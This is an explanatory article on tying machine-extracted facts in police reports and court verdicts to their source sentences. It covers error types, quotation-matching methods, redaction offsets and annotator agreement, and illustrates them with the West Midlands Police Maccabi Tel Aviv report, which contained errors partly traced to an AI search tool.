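# Linking automatically extracted facts to their source sentences in legal and police systems

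## Case narratives, extracted facts and the errors an audit must find

Information extraction automatically converts free text into structured entries for names, places, times, objects and the relations between them. It is useful to police forces, prosecutors and courts because much of their information about any event exists only as prose. A *case narrative* is the free-text account in a police report, complaint, statement or judgment. An *extracted fact* is one structured entry that software derives from a narrative, such as "stolen item = laptop". Its *source passage* is the sentence or shorter piece of text it supposedly came from, and a *source link* is the stored pointer from the fact to that passage.

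Once the facts are in a database, people search, count and act on them, mostly without going back to the source text. An auditor follows the link from a fact to its source passage and judges whether the passage supports it. That comparison is enough to find some errors, but in other cases the fact is wrong even though the link works and the passage is real.

### What the coded fields leave out

Most police records combine a set of structured fields with the officer's own account. *Ontology for Policing* (2026), a study of redacted police narratives from Rochester, describes the fields as coded categories, checkboxes and administrative data such as the case number, offence title and statute. The study concentrates on what the fields often lack: the details of the event, the people who took part, and the order in which things happened. In a court's case-management record, the charge, plea,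 hearing dates and outcome likewise fit into fields, but the reasons a judge believed one witness over another appear only in the judgment.

Fields that do exist also go unfilled. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes missing and inconsistent entries across the country's 43 police forces and attributes them to time pressure and differing systems, training and policies. Police recorded crime lost its accreditation as an official statistic more than ten years ago. CREST's researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelled incident narratives to recover missing entries from officers' short descriptions. The model found the right value in more than four cases out of five and processed 15,000 records in under three minutes. That speed is the appeal of extraction, and presumably also the reason nobody rereads the narratives afterwards.

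### Five sentences and three facts

The following burglary report is invented. V is the complainant, and a police officer wrote all five sentences.

- **S1.** V came home at 22:40 and found the rear door open.
- **S2.** The frame appeared splintered.
- **S3.** A neighbour told V he saw a man in a grey jacket in the alley.
- **S4.** V reported her laptop stolen.
- **S5.** V later phoned to say the laptop was at her office.

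Extraction systems process such a text in stages, which vary by design. *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) describes a prototype for police reports that combines three tasks. Multi-label classification attaches one or more labels to a stretch of text, which for the burglary might be "burglary" and "theft". Token classification marks words that name something of a known type, so "man" would be marked as a person, "grey jacket" as an item of clothing and "alley" as a location. Relationship extraction then links pairs of marked items, recording that the man wears the jacket and that he is in the alley. The prototype adds rules and outside knowledge sources to the three models. In many systems, the types come from an *ontology*, a formal list of types of things and events, with rules on how they may relate.

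Other designs give a large language model the whole text and have it fill in a form. *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (2025) applies this approach to police briefings on social media, and describes the need to follow a strict format across several interdependent fields as a particular difficulty. The choice of fields also affects how people are recorded. If the form has a field for "suspect description" but none for other people seen nearby, the man in the alley is either recorded as a suspect or left out.

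Suppose a system stores three facts from the burglary report: forced entry, linked to S2; a suspect in a grey jacket, linked to S3; and a stolen laptop, linked to S4. Each link leads to a sentence the officer wrote, but all three facts are misleading.

The officer wrote that the frame *appeared* splintered, S2 gives no date for the damage, and nobody in the narrative describes a break-in. Forced entry is therefore an *inferred fact*, one that follows from a rule or an assumption but that no sentence states. The assumption may be fair, and an officer at the door might well have made it, but this officer did not write it down. A count of forced entries will still group this case with those in which somebody found a crowbar in the lock. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), an essay on software that drafts police reports, argues that language models turn hedges into assertions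 because assertions are the more probable wording in the reports they learned from. Whether or not that holds in general, a yes/no field for forced entry loses the hedge even without a language model, because it cannot record "appeared".

The database entry for the man in the grey jacket is third-hand. A neighbour saw him and told V, who told the officer who wrote the report. S3 gives no time for the sighting, and the word "suspect" does not appear in the report. The man may have been a burglar, or he may have had an innocent reason to be there.

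The stolen laptop is a different kind of failure. S4 on its own supports the fact, because V reported the laptop stolen. But she withdrew the report in S5, and the system extracted nothing from S5. This is an *omission*, something in the narrative that the system failed to extract. Here the omission also left the system with a false fact that was reasonable at S4.

These failures show why auditors need more than one kind of test. A *verbatim check* tests whether the quoted passage occurs in the document, and all three facts pass it. *Support* means that a reader of the passage, in context, would accept the fact as stated, and none of the three facts has it. Context matters here because a reader who sees only S4 would accept that the laptop was stolen, but would not after also reading S5. In a real file, an officer might log V's phone call two days later in a supplementary report, and then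 even someone who read the whole first document would accept the theft.

A *consistency check* compares extracted facts with rules, with each other or with coded fields. Here it finds no conflict, because a forced door, a suspect and a stolen laptop are all typical of a burglary. If the system had also extracted "laptop location = V's office", a rule that an owner does not hold her own stolen property would have exposed the conflict. Misleading facts can agree with one another, so consistency is poor evidence that a record is correct.

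### Who uses the facts, and who disputes them

A crime analyst sees the three facts as cells in a table, and a search for a series of burglaries with forced rear doors returns this one. A supervisor sees the month's total and moves a patrol in response, and neither of them has much reason to read the narrative.

A prosecutor does have a reason, because the case will depend on what V and the neighbour can tell a court, and the defence is entitled to material that undermines the charge, which S5 plainly does. The defence lawyer starts with the word "suspect" and tries to find out who first used it. Keith Nachbar, a Wyoming defence lawyer quoted by SmarterArticles, points out that AI will not be taking the witness stand. A court can question the neighbour, V and the officer, but it has nobody to question about how the alley became a suspect's location unless the record shows how that happened.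 Inspectorates come later still, often after something has gone wrong, and may want to retrace hundreds of facts in a force whose staff have since moved on.

Maoro and Geierhos write that the people such a system affects are among those who may need to challenge its output. In the burglary, that means the man in the grey jacket, who does not know he is in the database. They also cite Marco Almada's earlier warning that a right to challenge a decision after it is made does not always protect people well, and conclude that designers should build in ways to challenge the system from the start.

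One practical answer is to keep extracted material out of court. Guillaume Delepine heads Longeye, a startup that is testing AI systems to search jail calls, interviews and police footage. In Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), he says that about 70% of investigators report lacking the time to review all the digital evidence they collect. He tells agencies "Don't bring the chatbot to court" and advises them to use it to find the moment in the evidence that matters, and bring that instead. The advice is sensible, but it depends on a working link from the software's answer back to the evidence, and it doesn't help the analyst and the supervisor, whose decisions never reach a court.

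### Accuracy, explanation and auditability

Performance figures, explanations of an extraction system's behaviour and tools for third-party scrutiny are separate things, though sales material and policy papers often present them together. Maoro and Geierhos give each its own entry in their list of requirements.

*Accuracy* is the share of facts that a system gets right. Developers measure it by comparing the output with a *reference annotation*, the answer that human annotators settled on for the same text. Accuracy describes performance over a whole set of documents, so it is little help in judging any one fact. CREST's researchers let their model accept a value automatically only when its confidence passed a threshold, and sent the remaining records to human reviewers. About 60% of records could then skip review, with an error rate of about 5%. If those rates held across the 15,000 records,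 9,000 would pass automatically and about 450 of them would contain a wrong value, with nothing to identify them. The model did worse on values that were rare in its training data, and it most often confused categories that were close in meaning. Someone whose case involves a rare category therefore faces a higher risk of error than the average suggests.

An *explanation of the model* describes why the model produced a given output. It might be a confidence score, a display of the words that weighed most, or a change to the text that would have changed the result. For the man in the alley, a good explanation might show that "man" and "alley", in a report labelled as burglary, led the model to choose "suspect". That explanation could be entirely faithful to how the model works, and it would help an engineer repair the system, but the record would still list the man as a suspect.

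*Auditability* means that an outsider can trace a fact from the database entry to the source passage, to the right version of the document, and to whoever checked or changed the entry. The outsider doesn't need to access or understand the model. An index card with a page number, for example, is auditable in this sense even though no model is involved. Auditing an automated system requires the source link and a *validation log*, which records how the system produced each fact and who checked, changed and approved it. European law prescribes part of this log.

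An auditable fact can be false, as the three burglary facts are, but an outsider can discover the error quickly by reading one sentence for the forced entry and two for the laptop. Conversely, a system could be right 99 times in 100 but store no links, and a defendant whose record was the hundredth could show the error only by rereading the whole file. Low accuracy, however, reduces the value of good links. Maoro and Geierhos cite earlier research in which poor performance added to the work of contesting a system's output, because users had to correct it constantly.

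### Eight claims set against their sources

A case from England shows what happens when somebody traces each claim in a police document back to its source. Officers and staff of West Midlands Police compiled the document without an extraction system, though it turned out that they had made some use of an AI search tool. The comparison is still fair because the document, like a fact database, reduced many sources to short statements that other people then relied on.

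Aston Villa were to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group followed the police's recommendation and decided that no away supporters should attend. The police had relied heavily on the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier in assessing the risk. After public criticism, the group's chair asked for a written report of the information and intelligence behind the assessment, and the police supplied one for a further meeting on 24 October.

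Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined that report at the Home Secretary's request. In a letter of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) quoted eight statements from the report and compared each with the evidence. By then his inspectors had received about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews, including with the Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match.

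One of the eight was invented. The report listed Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That game never took place, so there was no true source passage to find.

The report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, a figure that seems to belong to another event. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force as their understanding of the number deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. The force's own records of the briefing gave about 2,000. It is unclear how the larger number got into the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), from a parliamentary inquiry into the same decision, notes that the then chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted the 5,000 figure was a "professional assumption".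 It also says that a letter from the force to the advisory group on 10 October had given the figure as 2,000. The force produced the letter and the report a fortnight apart, and a consistency check between them would have caught the discrepancy without anyone having to contact the Dutch police.

Another statement was that more than 200 of the 2,800 travelling Israeli fans were "linked to the Israeli Defence Forces". Cooke called this a conflation of multiple sources, incorrectly stated as fact. A claim merged from several sources is awkward to audit because each source may contain only part of it.

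The largest group of errors consists of overstatements, most of which turned one incident, or very few, into many. The report claimed that hundreds of fans tore down Palestinian flags, but the Dutch police told the inspectors of one flag, and the official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags. It also described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers. One official report mentions a single reported assault on one driver, and it is unclear whether anyone was in the other taxis that were attacked. The "several" injured officers were in fact one officer, who had hearing loss. The report also overstated who was targeted, claiming that 500 to 600 fans had intentionally targeted Muslim communities. Cooke accepted that fans had targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but the Dutch police had seen no significant disorder outside the city centre, and the city's Muslim residential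 communities are generally elsewhere.

The remaining statement reversed the roles. The force reported that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, the one person who went into a canal was a Maccabi supporter, and those who threw him in were apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group. The fans, the throwing and the water all appear in the source, so a keyword search for them would have found the relevant passage and seemed to confirm the false claim. The official Dutch reports also confirm the supporter's version of events, and Cooke says that the force had already assessed those reports.

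### What came from an AI tool, and what nobody could check

In the letter, Cooke attributed only the invented match to an AI tool. An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford had told the inspectors and Parliament that the force had not used AI for the report, and corrected this in writing on 12 January. In February, the Home Affairs Committee reported that it had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. It described the false claims about the fans' behaviour in the report of 24 October as partly AI-generated.

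The committee did not classify each of those claims as a human or machine error. A reader of the published record therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the reversed canal incident began with a person misreading a Dutch report or with somebody copying a Copilot answer. These errors would need different remedies. The committee had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to Guildford. A log of each statement's origin would reveal such use.

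In August 2026, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff, but it has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate repeated the Copilot account in its full report in September and called on chief constables to put robust quality checks around any AI-assisted intelligence product.

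On 1 October 2025, an officer from the force discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders in an online video meeting that nobody recorded. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Documents and interviewees' accounts differ, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said or how the officer had understood it. The email survives, so a source link could point to it and a verbatim check would pass, but neither would show whether the email accurately reported the conversation.

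Case narratives very often have this limit. An officer's report is already somebody's account of things seen and heard, and even the best link can only lead back to that account. In the burglary, the grey jacket can be traced only as far as an officer's wording of V's version of what a neighbour said.

### Omissions and misattributed speech

Cooke's comparison started from statements in the report, which is a good way to find false statements but cannot reveal what the report leaves out. The Home Affairs Committee, which had access to the force's intelligence log, found that West Midlands Police had received intelligence about calls in some local communities to "arm themselves" ahead of the match. But the information the force presented to the advisory group focused on the risk from the visiting fans. Correcting all eight statements would not have removed this imbalance. To find an omission,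 an auditor has to start with the narrative and check what was never extracted as a fact. This is slower because most sentences in most narratives rightly yield no facts.

A report can also attribute a real conversation to people who took no part in it. The force told the advisory group that Jewish community groups in Birmingham had raised concerns about the match. The committee found that the force had consulted the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish security charity, before the decision, but had not consulted local Jewish representatives. According to Cooke, the Trust's representative had warned the force that he did not speak for the local community.

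Software can make the same mistake. In December 2025, according to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, report-writing software on trial in Heber City, Utah, produced a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. A body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The words were on the recording, so a link to the audio would have been genuine, but they came from the film.

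These two additions make the list of error types complete enough to work with. Each type can arise from the five sentences of the burglary report.

| Error type | A fact a system might store | What the narrative contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Suspect left in a van | No vehicle anywhere |
| Figure from another event | Burglary took place at 22:40 | 22:40 is when V came home (S1) |
| Merged sources | Neighbour saw a man at the splintered door | The splintered frame is in S2; the neighbour's man is in the alley (S3) |
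| Overstatement | Forced entry | A frame that appeared splintered (S2) |
| Reversed roles | V told a neighbour about a man in the alley | The neighbour told V (S3) |
| Omission | Stolen laptop, with no later correction | The laptop was at V's office (S5) |
| Misattributed speech | V saw a man in a grey jacket | The neighbour saw him and told V (S3) |

A verbatim check can catch the van error, provided the system has to quote a passage about the van and cannot attach a real sentence about something else. It catches none of the other errors in the table. The time in the second row, for example, passes because it appears exactly in S1.

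Errors of these kinds may not cancel out over many cases. Seven of Cooke's eight statements made the Amsterdam disorder look larger or the visiting supporters more dangerous, and he concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. A fixed form can skew an extraction system's errors in a similar way, even without confirmation bias. If the only slot for a stranger near the scene is "suspect", the system will record bystanders as suspects in every report where they appear, and no opposite error will offset the inflated number of suspects.

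## How a language model's answer is tied to a passage in the document

The three misleading facts in the burglary report all had working links. These links have to be engineered because a language model answers in newly written text and has no built-in way to point to a passage in its input. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) contrasts such models with older encoder models, which label each word of the input in place and so keep its position. With a generative model, a separate program has to use the model's answer to locate the passage.

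The process usually has four steps. The model returns a value with a quotation, for example "stolen item = laptop" and "V reported her laptop stolen". The program searches the narrative for the quotation. If it finds the quotation, it stores where the quotation starts and ends. It *normalises* the value only after that, which means converting it to the standard form that the database expects.

Normalisation comes last because a normalised value may not appear in the document. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Slovak criminal verdicts that can turn a description of a vehicle into the category "car", a full address into a municipality, and the start and end dates of a driving ban into a duration. Searching for "car" would find nothing in a verdict that mentions only a Škoda Octavia. Keeping the original words also lets an auditor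 see whether a wrong value came from the wrong passage or from a bad conversion of the right one. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a similar system for sentencing in traffic cases. It stores a "Reference Text" with every sentencing factor, and a person must validate the factors before a judgment relies on them.

### Copied text, positions, tags and sentence numbers

The stored link needs some form of address. The word "laptop" is a good test because it occurs twice in the burglary report, in S4, where V reports the theft, and in S5, where she withdraws that report.

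| Form of address | Address of "laptop" in S5 | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | "laptop" | S4 contains the same word, and a model may alter words as it copies them |
| Character positions | 202 to 207 | Models count characters badly, and any earlier edit moves the word |
| Inserted tag | A numbered marker on each side of the word | Overlapping and interrupted passages are awkward to mark |
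| Sentence number | 5 | One sentence may hold several facts, and two programs may split the text differently |

The positions in the table count from 1 and assume that the five sentences follow one another with single spaces between them.

Semin and colleagues note that language models tend to "fix" a text while copying it, which is a risk even though copying seems the safest of these methods. The models correct typing errors, change capitals and sometimes correct factual mistakes. In one test, the input spelled a French town "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens", which an exact search could not find. In a police file, an unnoticed correction is worse than a failed search. If an officer wrote the wrong date and the model quotes the right one, the reviewer won't see a mistake that the defence might want to know about.

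Asking the model for character positions avoids copying but works poorly. Semin and colleagues compared the methods on several tasks, including finding the names of people, organisations and places in thirteen languages. They scored each method out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of marked characters that were correct with the share of correct characters that the model marked. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, scored 82.8 when it inserted tags, 81.7 when it copied the names and 27.7 when it gave positions. Printing a position number before each word of the input raised the score for positions to 70.0. Tagging was the most consistent method across the tasks, but it requires the model to write out the whole text again, which takes a lot of computation for a long statement with few facts in it.

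The researchers also tested the same Llama model on repeated phrases. They generated 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words and asked for a phrase only where certain words did or did not appear next to it. The model scored 48.5 when it only copied the text and 86.5 when it also gave the occurrence number, such as first or second. The occurrence number did not clearly help with ordinary names, since most were unambiguous. Police narratives probably fall between these two cases, because phrases like "the suspect" and "the vehicle" recur throughout them.

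Another remedy is to store the neighbouring words. The W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, has an annotation format that records an exact quotation with a little of the text before and after it. For the laptop in S5, the record would hold "to say the" before the quotation and "was at her office" after it. This record can still be used to find the passage after edits elsewhere in the document. It makes sense to store positions as well, because they are quick to use and can be checked against the quotation to see whether they are out of date.

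A model can easily return sentence numbers if the program prints them in the input, and these may be enough for a short police report. They suit Slovak verdicts less well. Knap and colleagues print an example in which one sentence gives the time of driving as 22:05 and then lists breath tests at 22:08:21 and 22:42:11, with readings of 1.27 and 1.09 milligrams of alcohol per litre. A link to the sentence would not show which of the three times the system took as the time of the offence. Their system therefore combines copying with numbering. The model first copies the relevant words, and a program then finds them in the verdict and puts numbered tags around them. Later stages refer only to the tag numbers, so they do not have to copy or count again.

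Semin and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the model from miscopying quotations. While the model writes a quotation, their program blocks every continuation that does not follow the input text. The method needs direct access to the model's calculations, so it works on a locally run model, and it does not identify which of two identical phrases the model is quoting. Every quotation also passes the verbatim check, even one attached to an invented van, so only a person judging whether the sentence supports the fact can catch the error.

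### Exact search, then approximate search

Without that restriction, the program needs a search that tolerates harmless differences. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents an open-source library that maps each extracted item to character positions in the source. *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to an open-source port of LangExtract, describes a search that works roughly as follows.

1. Look for the quotation's words as an unbroken run, ignoring capitals. If several extractions quote the same words, assign them to successive occurrences.
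2. Failing that, look for the longest run that begins with the quotation's first word, and link only that opening part.
3. Failing that, look for the quotation's words in the right order with gaps between them, after trimming word endings. Accept the result if enough of the quotation matches and the matching words lie close enough together.
4. Failing that, store the status "not found" and leave the position empty.

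In the third step, the LangExtract port by default requires at least 75% of the quotation's words to match, and the matching words must make up at least a third of the stretch of text they cover. The port stores the kind of match with each link, so an auditor can read the approximate matches first. The first step can still link a fact to the wrong sentence. If the model extracts "laptop location = V's office" and quotes only the word "laptop", the link goes to S4, the sentence about the theft.

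The third step can accept a quotation that contains an invented detail. If the model quotes S2 as "Wooden frame appeared splintered", three of the four words match. That is exactly 75%, so the program accepts the quotation although nobody mentioned wood.

Other systems use a similarity score. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which checks quotations from scientific papers, calculates 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts, and accepts scores above 0.6. If a witness said "The door was not locked" and the model quotes "The door was locked", four words match and the two texts contain nine words in total, so the misquotation passes with a score of 8/9, or 0.89. Omitting "not" from a longer quotation would give an even higher score, because a larger share of the words would match. An approximate search therefore needs a second test that compares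 the two texts word by word and flags any change to a negation, number, name or hedge.

The choice of threshold is a trade-off between accepting fabricated text and rejecting genuine text. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measured this trade-off on 115 titles of scientific works cited by language models. At a threshold of 80% similarity, the program accepted 24 fabricated titles. At 90% it accepted 8 and rejected 3 genuine ones. At 95% it rejected more genuine titles, mostly over small differences such as a missing subtitle, with no gain in overall accuracy. Titles are short and fairly uniform, so 90% is only a starting point for witness statements, and a police force would have to repeat the test on its own documents.

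The format of the document can matter more than the threshold. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 7.7% of a model's quotations fell below a threshold of 80%, and 6.1% fell below 70%. Leaving out text that described tables and figures cut the failure rate at the 80% threshold to 1.4%. Charge sheets and property lists are largely tables, so quotations from them may fail more often than quotations from the narrative.

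### How often models quote correctly

Language models differ widely in how accurately they quote a source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines, with a verbatim quotation for every claim. The share of quotations that passed the verbatim check ranged from 66% for GPT-4.1 mini to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The check allowed for differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, and for an ellipsis in the middle. With these allowances, 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, although it copied only 45% character for character. Allowing an ellipsis is risky in a legal file. For example, "V reported her laptop ... at her office" joins two pieces of the burglary report but misstates what V did.

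*VetScore* (2026) found a similar spread on veterinary questions, where 93% of quotations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% from Mistral Small 4 were exact matches. Most of the unmatched quotations differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model made something up. Both studies used clean published text, so police narratives with abbreviations and typing errors would probably produce more failures.

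After an approximate match, the system should store the document's wording instead of the model's. *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Slovak verdicts, used a model to copy out the court's description of the offence, then found each passage in the verdict and replaced the model's version with the exact text. Of 100 descriptions produced by Gemini Flash 2.0, only 26 were identical to the originals, 71 were 95–99% similar and one was less than 90% similar. The model's output averaged 1,257 characters, so a 5% difference could amount to about 60 characters, enough for a date or a sum of money. Any value the model had already derived from its altered wording would remain wrong, which is another reason to normalise values after the search and from the document's words.

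### Scanned and redacted documents

Many case files reach the software as scans. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text, and the verbatim check then compares the quotation with that text. *GutenOCR* (2026) argues that misread letters are often a smaller problem for later extraction than missing regions, unstable text order and weak links back to the page image. If OCR reads across two columns of a form, it may break up a sentence that is legible on paper.

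An OCR error can also make the check reject a correct answer. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a system that accepts a value only if it occurs verbatim in the OCR text. The model also receives the page image and may read a figure correctly where the OCR did not, but the check then rejects the correct figure. This caused little trouble because OCR makes few errors on transactional documents. Handwritten statements are likely to be harder. Trying different OCR software is worthwhile before concluding that a passage does not exist. In *AtomCite* (2026), a study of page citations in long documents, changing the software raised the share of supported citations that the check recognised by 7 to 15 percentage points.

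Converting documents to text can introduce errors even when the documents were never scanned. Slovak courts space out the letters of certain headings, L I K E T H I S, and converting the files adds stray breaks. Bendová and colleagues first searched 400 verdicts for a short list of fixed phrases and found the description of the offence in 40.5%. With a longer list and patterns that allowed for spaces and breaks, they found it in 97%.

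Corrections to the text need their own record. *From OCR to Analysis* (2026) proposes recording each correction's position, the original and corrected wording, and whether a rule, a model or a person made it. In its example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74 and no human approval. Anyone who later finds the name Madison in the database can trace it to that correction.

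Redaction shifts character positions by a predictable amount. Suppose S3 originally began "A neighbour, John Doe, told V", and the police replaced the name with "[PERSON_1]" before sending the report to a language model. The name has eight characters and the placeholder has ten, so everything after it appears two characters later. The word "laptop" in S4 occupies characters 172 to 177 in the original and 174 to 179 in the redacted copy. If a program applied the redacted positions to the original, it would highlight "ptop s".

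The remedy is to keep a list of every replacement, with its position and the lengths of the placeholder and the original text. To convert a position in the redacted text to one in the original, a program subtracts the total of (placeholder length − original length) for all earlier replacements. Here that gives 174 − 2 = 172. If the passage contains a placeholder, the program has to return the whole name. The verbatim check must run on the copy that the model read, because "[PERSON_1]" does not occur in the original. Redacted narratives, such as the Rochester police reports, are common in research. A prosecutor may also give the defence a copy with different redactions, which needs its own list. If a list includes the removed names, it requires the same protection as the unredacted report.

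Counting in different units causes a similar drift. The LangExtract port gives positions in bytes, the units computers use to store text. An unaccented letter takes one byte, but the "Š" in Škoda takes two in the most common encoding. If a program reads byte positions as character positions, its error grows by one place after each such letter. This error would not show up in a test on an English file.

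### When the search finds nothing

Some quotations are still not found in the document after these steps, and systems handle them differently. The LangExtract port keeps the extraction in its output with the status "not found" and no position. Two systems for legal use from 2026 show the effects of keeping or deleting such material.

*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) presents LEXI, which helps lawyers examine a company's documents before a client buys it. For each question, a language model returns an answer, an explanation and one or more quotations with page numbers. It also labels the answer "exact" if it copied the words, "inferred" if it had to deduce or reformat something, and "not_found" if the document lacks the information. A program then searches the document for each quotation and, if it finds it, highlights the passage on the page for the lawyer.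 If it doesn't, the answer stays but has no highlight. A lawyer must review every answer before it enters the client's report.

The researchers do not report what share of quotations LEXI fails to find. A human expert compared 41 answers with the reference annotations and found them all correct, but the comparison did not include the quotations. LEXI's links therefore remain untested, and 41 answers are too few to firmly estimate even the answers' accuracy.

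In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, to extract legal issues from 328,605 Italian tax judgments for about $1,150. Their system deletes any extracted reference to a statute, case, administrative practice or legal principle that it cannot find in the judgment. At that scale, nobody could inspect every failed match. The model also summarises the facts of each case in its own words, and no automatic check compares those summaries with the judgment.

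For most references, the program first searches the judgment for the same text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. If that fails, a citation parser converts references to standard identifiers, so that two ways of writing the same statute match. As a last resort, the program looks for the cited document's number and then for its year within 100 characters on either side. Legal principles have no numbers, so two experts listed 182 recognised principles, and a principle has to appear both on that list and in the judgment.

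The experts checked 264 references in 50 judgments and classed 31 as fabricated. Twelve of these were phrases that occurred in the judgment but were not legal principles, so a plain verbatim check would have passed them. The filter removed 29 of the 31, which cut the share of fabricated references from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two it missed named the wrong court or authority, but had a number and year that also occurred close together in the judgment.

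The filter also deleted 7 of the 233 genuine references. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 46,000 genuine references would be missing and about 13,000 fabricated ones would remain, though both estimates are based on a handful of cases. Lawyers can tolerate some missing references, since the judgment is still available. Deletion is more dangerous in a crime database. If a system extracted "laptop location = V's office" from S5 but garbled the quotation, deleting that fact would leave the laptop recorded as stolen. It seems safer to keep such a fact, mark it as unlocated and have somebody read the narrative before the theft is counted.

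### Two hundred drink-driving verdicts

Finding a quotation in the document shows that the words exist, but not that they are the right words. Knap and colleagues measured this on verdicts from a collection of 126,795 Slovak criminal judgments from 2018 to 2022. They randomly sampled 200 court descriptions of drink-driving and similar offences, all from judgments that dealt with a single offence.

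Four law students marked passages in the descriptions and assigned them to predefined items such as the time of the offence, the substance used and the reason the police stopped the driver. Two students independently annotated each description. When they disagreed, someone who had not done the original marking decided the reference annotation without seeing any model output. After a first round, the researchers revised the definitions, categories and rules, and the students annotated the descriptions again. GPT-5.6 Terra extracted the same items using each version of the instructions.

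The researchers counted a passage as correct if it overlapped with the reference passage by at least 50%, and a value as correct if it matched the reference category. With the revised instructions, value accuracy rose from 0.518 to 0.696 and passage accuracy from 0.552 to 0.639.

Part of the gain may not carry over to other verdicts. The researchers used the first round's results to revise the instructions, then tested the new version on the same 200 descriptions. The reference annotations also changed along with the instructions. Despite the overall gain, accuracy for the reason for the police check fell from 0.217 to 0.156.

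With the revised instructions, simple average accuracy over the seven items with fixed categories was 0.68 for values and 0.55 for passages. The two overall figures are similar, but they cover different items. Overall value accuracy covers only those seven, while overall passage accuracy covers all the items, including easy ones such as the date of the offence (0.985).

The gap is widest for licence status and nearly as wide for the substance used, where the model chose the right value in 92.3% of cases and the right passage in 63.9%. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 28% had a correct value but a passage that did not match the reference. One possible reason is that several passages can support the same value. The example verdict mentions alcoholic drinks once and alcohol in the driver's breath twice, but the reference annotation may contain only one of these passages. A model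 could also guess "alcohol" from the type of case and quote a passage that doesn't support it.

The 50% rule cannot distinguish a good alternative passage from an irrelevant one, so the 63.9% probably understates how many links would satisfy a reader. A person still has to read the passage to tell which it is, even when value accuracy is high. The model can also find the right passage but give the wrong value. For refusal of a test, it found the right passage in 72.2% of cases but the right value in only 66.7%, so at least some of its errors came from misreading the right passage.

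### Kappa and repeated runs

Low accuracy can also mean that the question is unclear, and one sign of this is disagreement between human annotators. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when one answer is very common, since two people who always tick "car" will agree on most traffic cases without reading them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Under the first instructions, the Slovak students agreed on the type of vehicle in 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.39. Under the revised instructions, they agreed on the type of road in 71% of cases, but with a kappa of 0.63. The formula implies that chance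 would have produced about 68% agreement on vehicles and 23% on roads.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all answers fall into one or two categories. Piccioli and colleagues had two experts rate the form of the model's summaries from 1 to 5. The experts gave the same rating in 79% of cases and were never more than a point apart, but kappa was −0.11 because almost every rating was a 4 or a 5. It is best to report kappa alongside the percentage of identical ratings.

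Knap and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Terra twice with the same instructions and compared the runs. On all seven items with fixed categories, the two runs agreed with each other more than the model agreed with the reference annotations. The difference was largest on the reason for the police check, where kappa was 0.67 between the runs and 0.12 against the reference.

The students also had trouble with this item, and their kappa was 0.47. If a driver was weaving across the road, the police might have suspected drink or simply seen a traffic offence, and the instructions did not specify which category applied. A model that consistently favours one category will repeat its answer whether or not it is right. An agency that runs its extraction twice and accepts any matching answers would accept these errors too.

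Comparing different models reveals more. On the reason for the check, kappa between GPT-5.6 Terra and two other OpenAI models was only 0.17 and 0.20, which clearly indicated a problem without any human annotation. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for software that reads molecular structures from images in chemistry journals. When one program read a redrawn version of its own answer, it produced the same structure 92% of the time, but this consistency was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among four different programs separated them well. Two language models from the same company may be more alike than those four programs, so their agreement should be trusted less.

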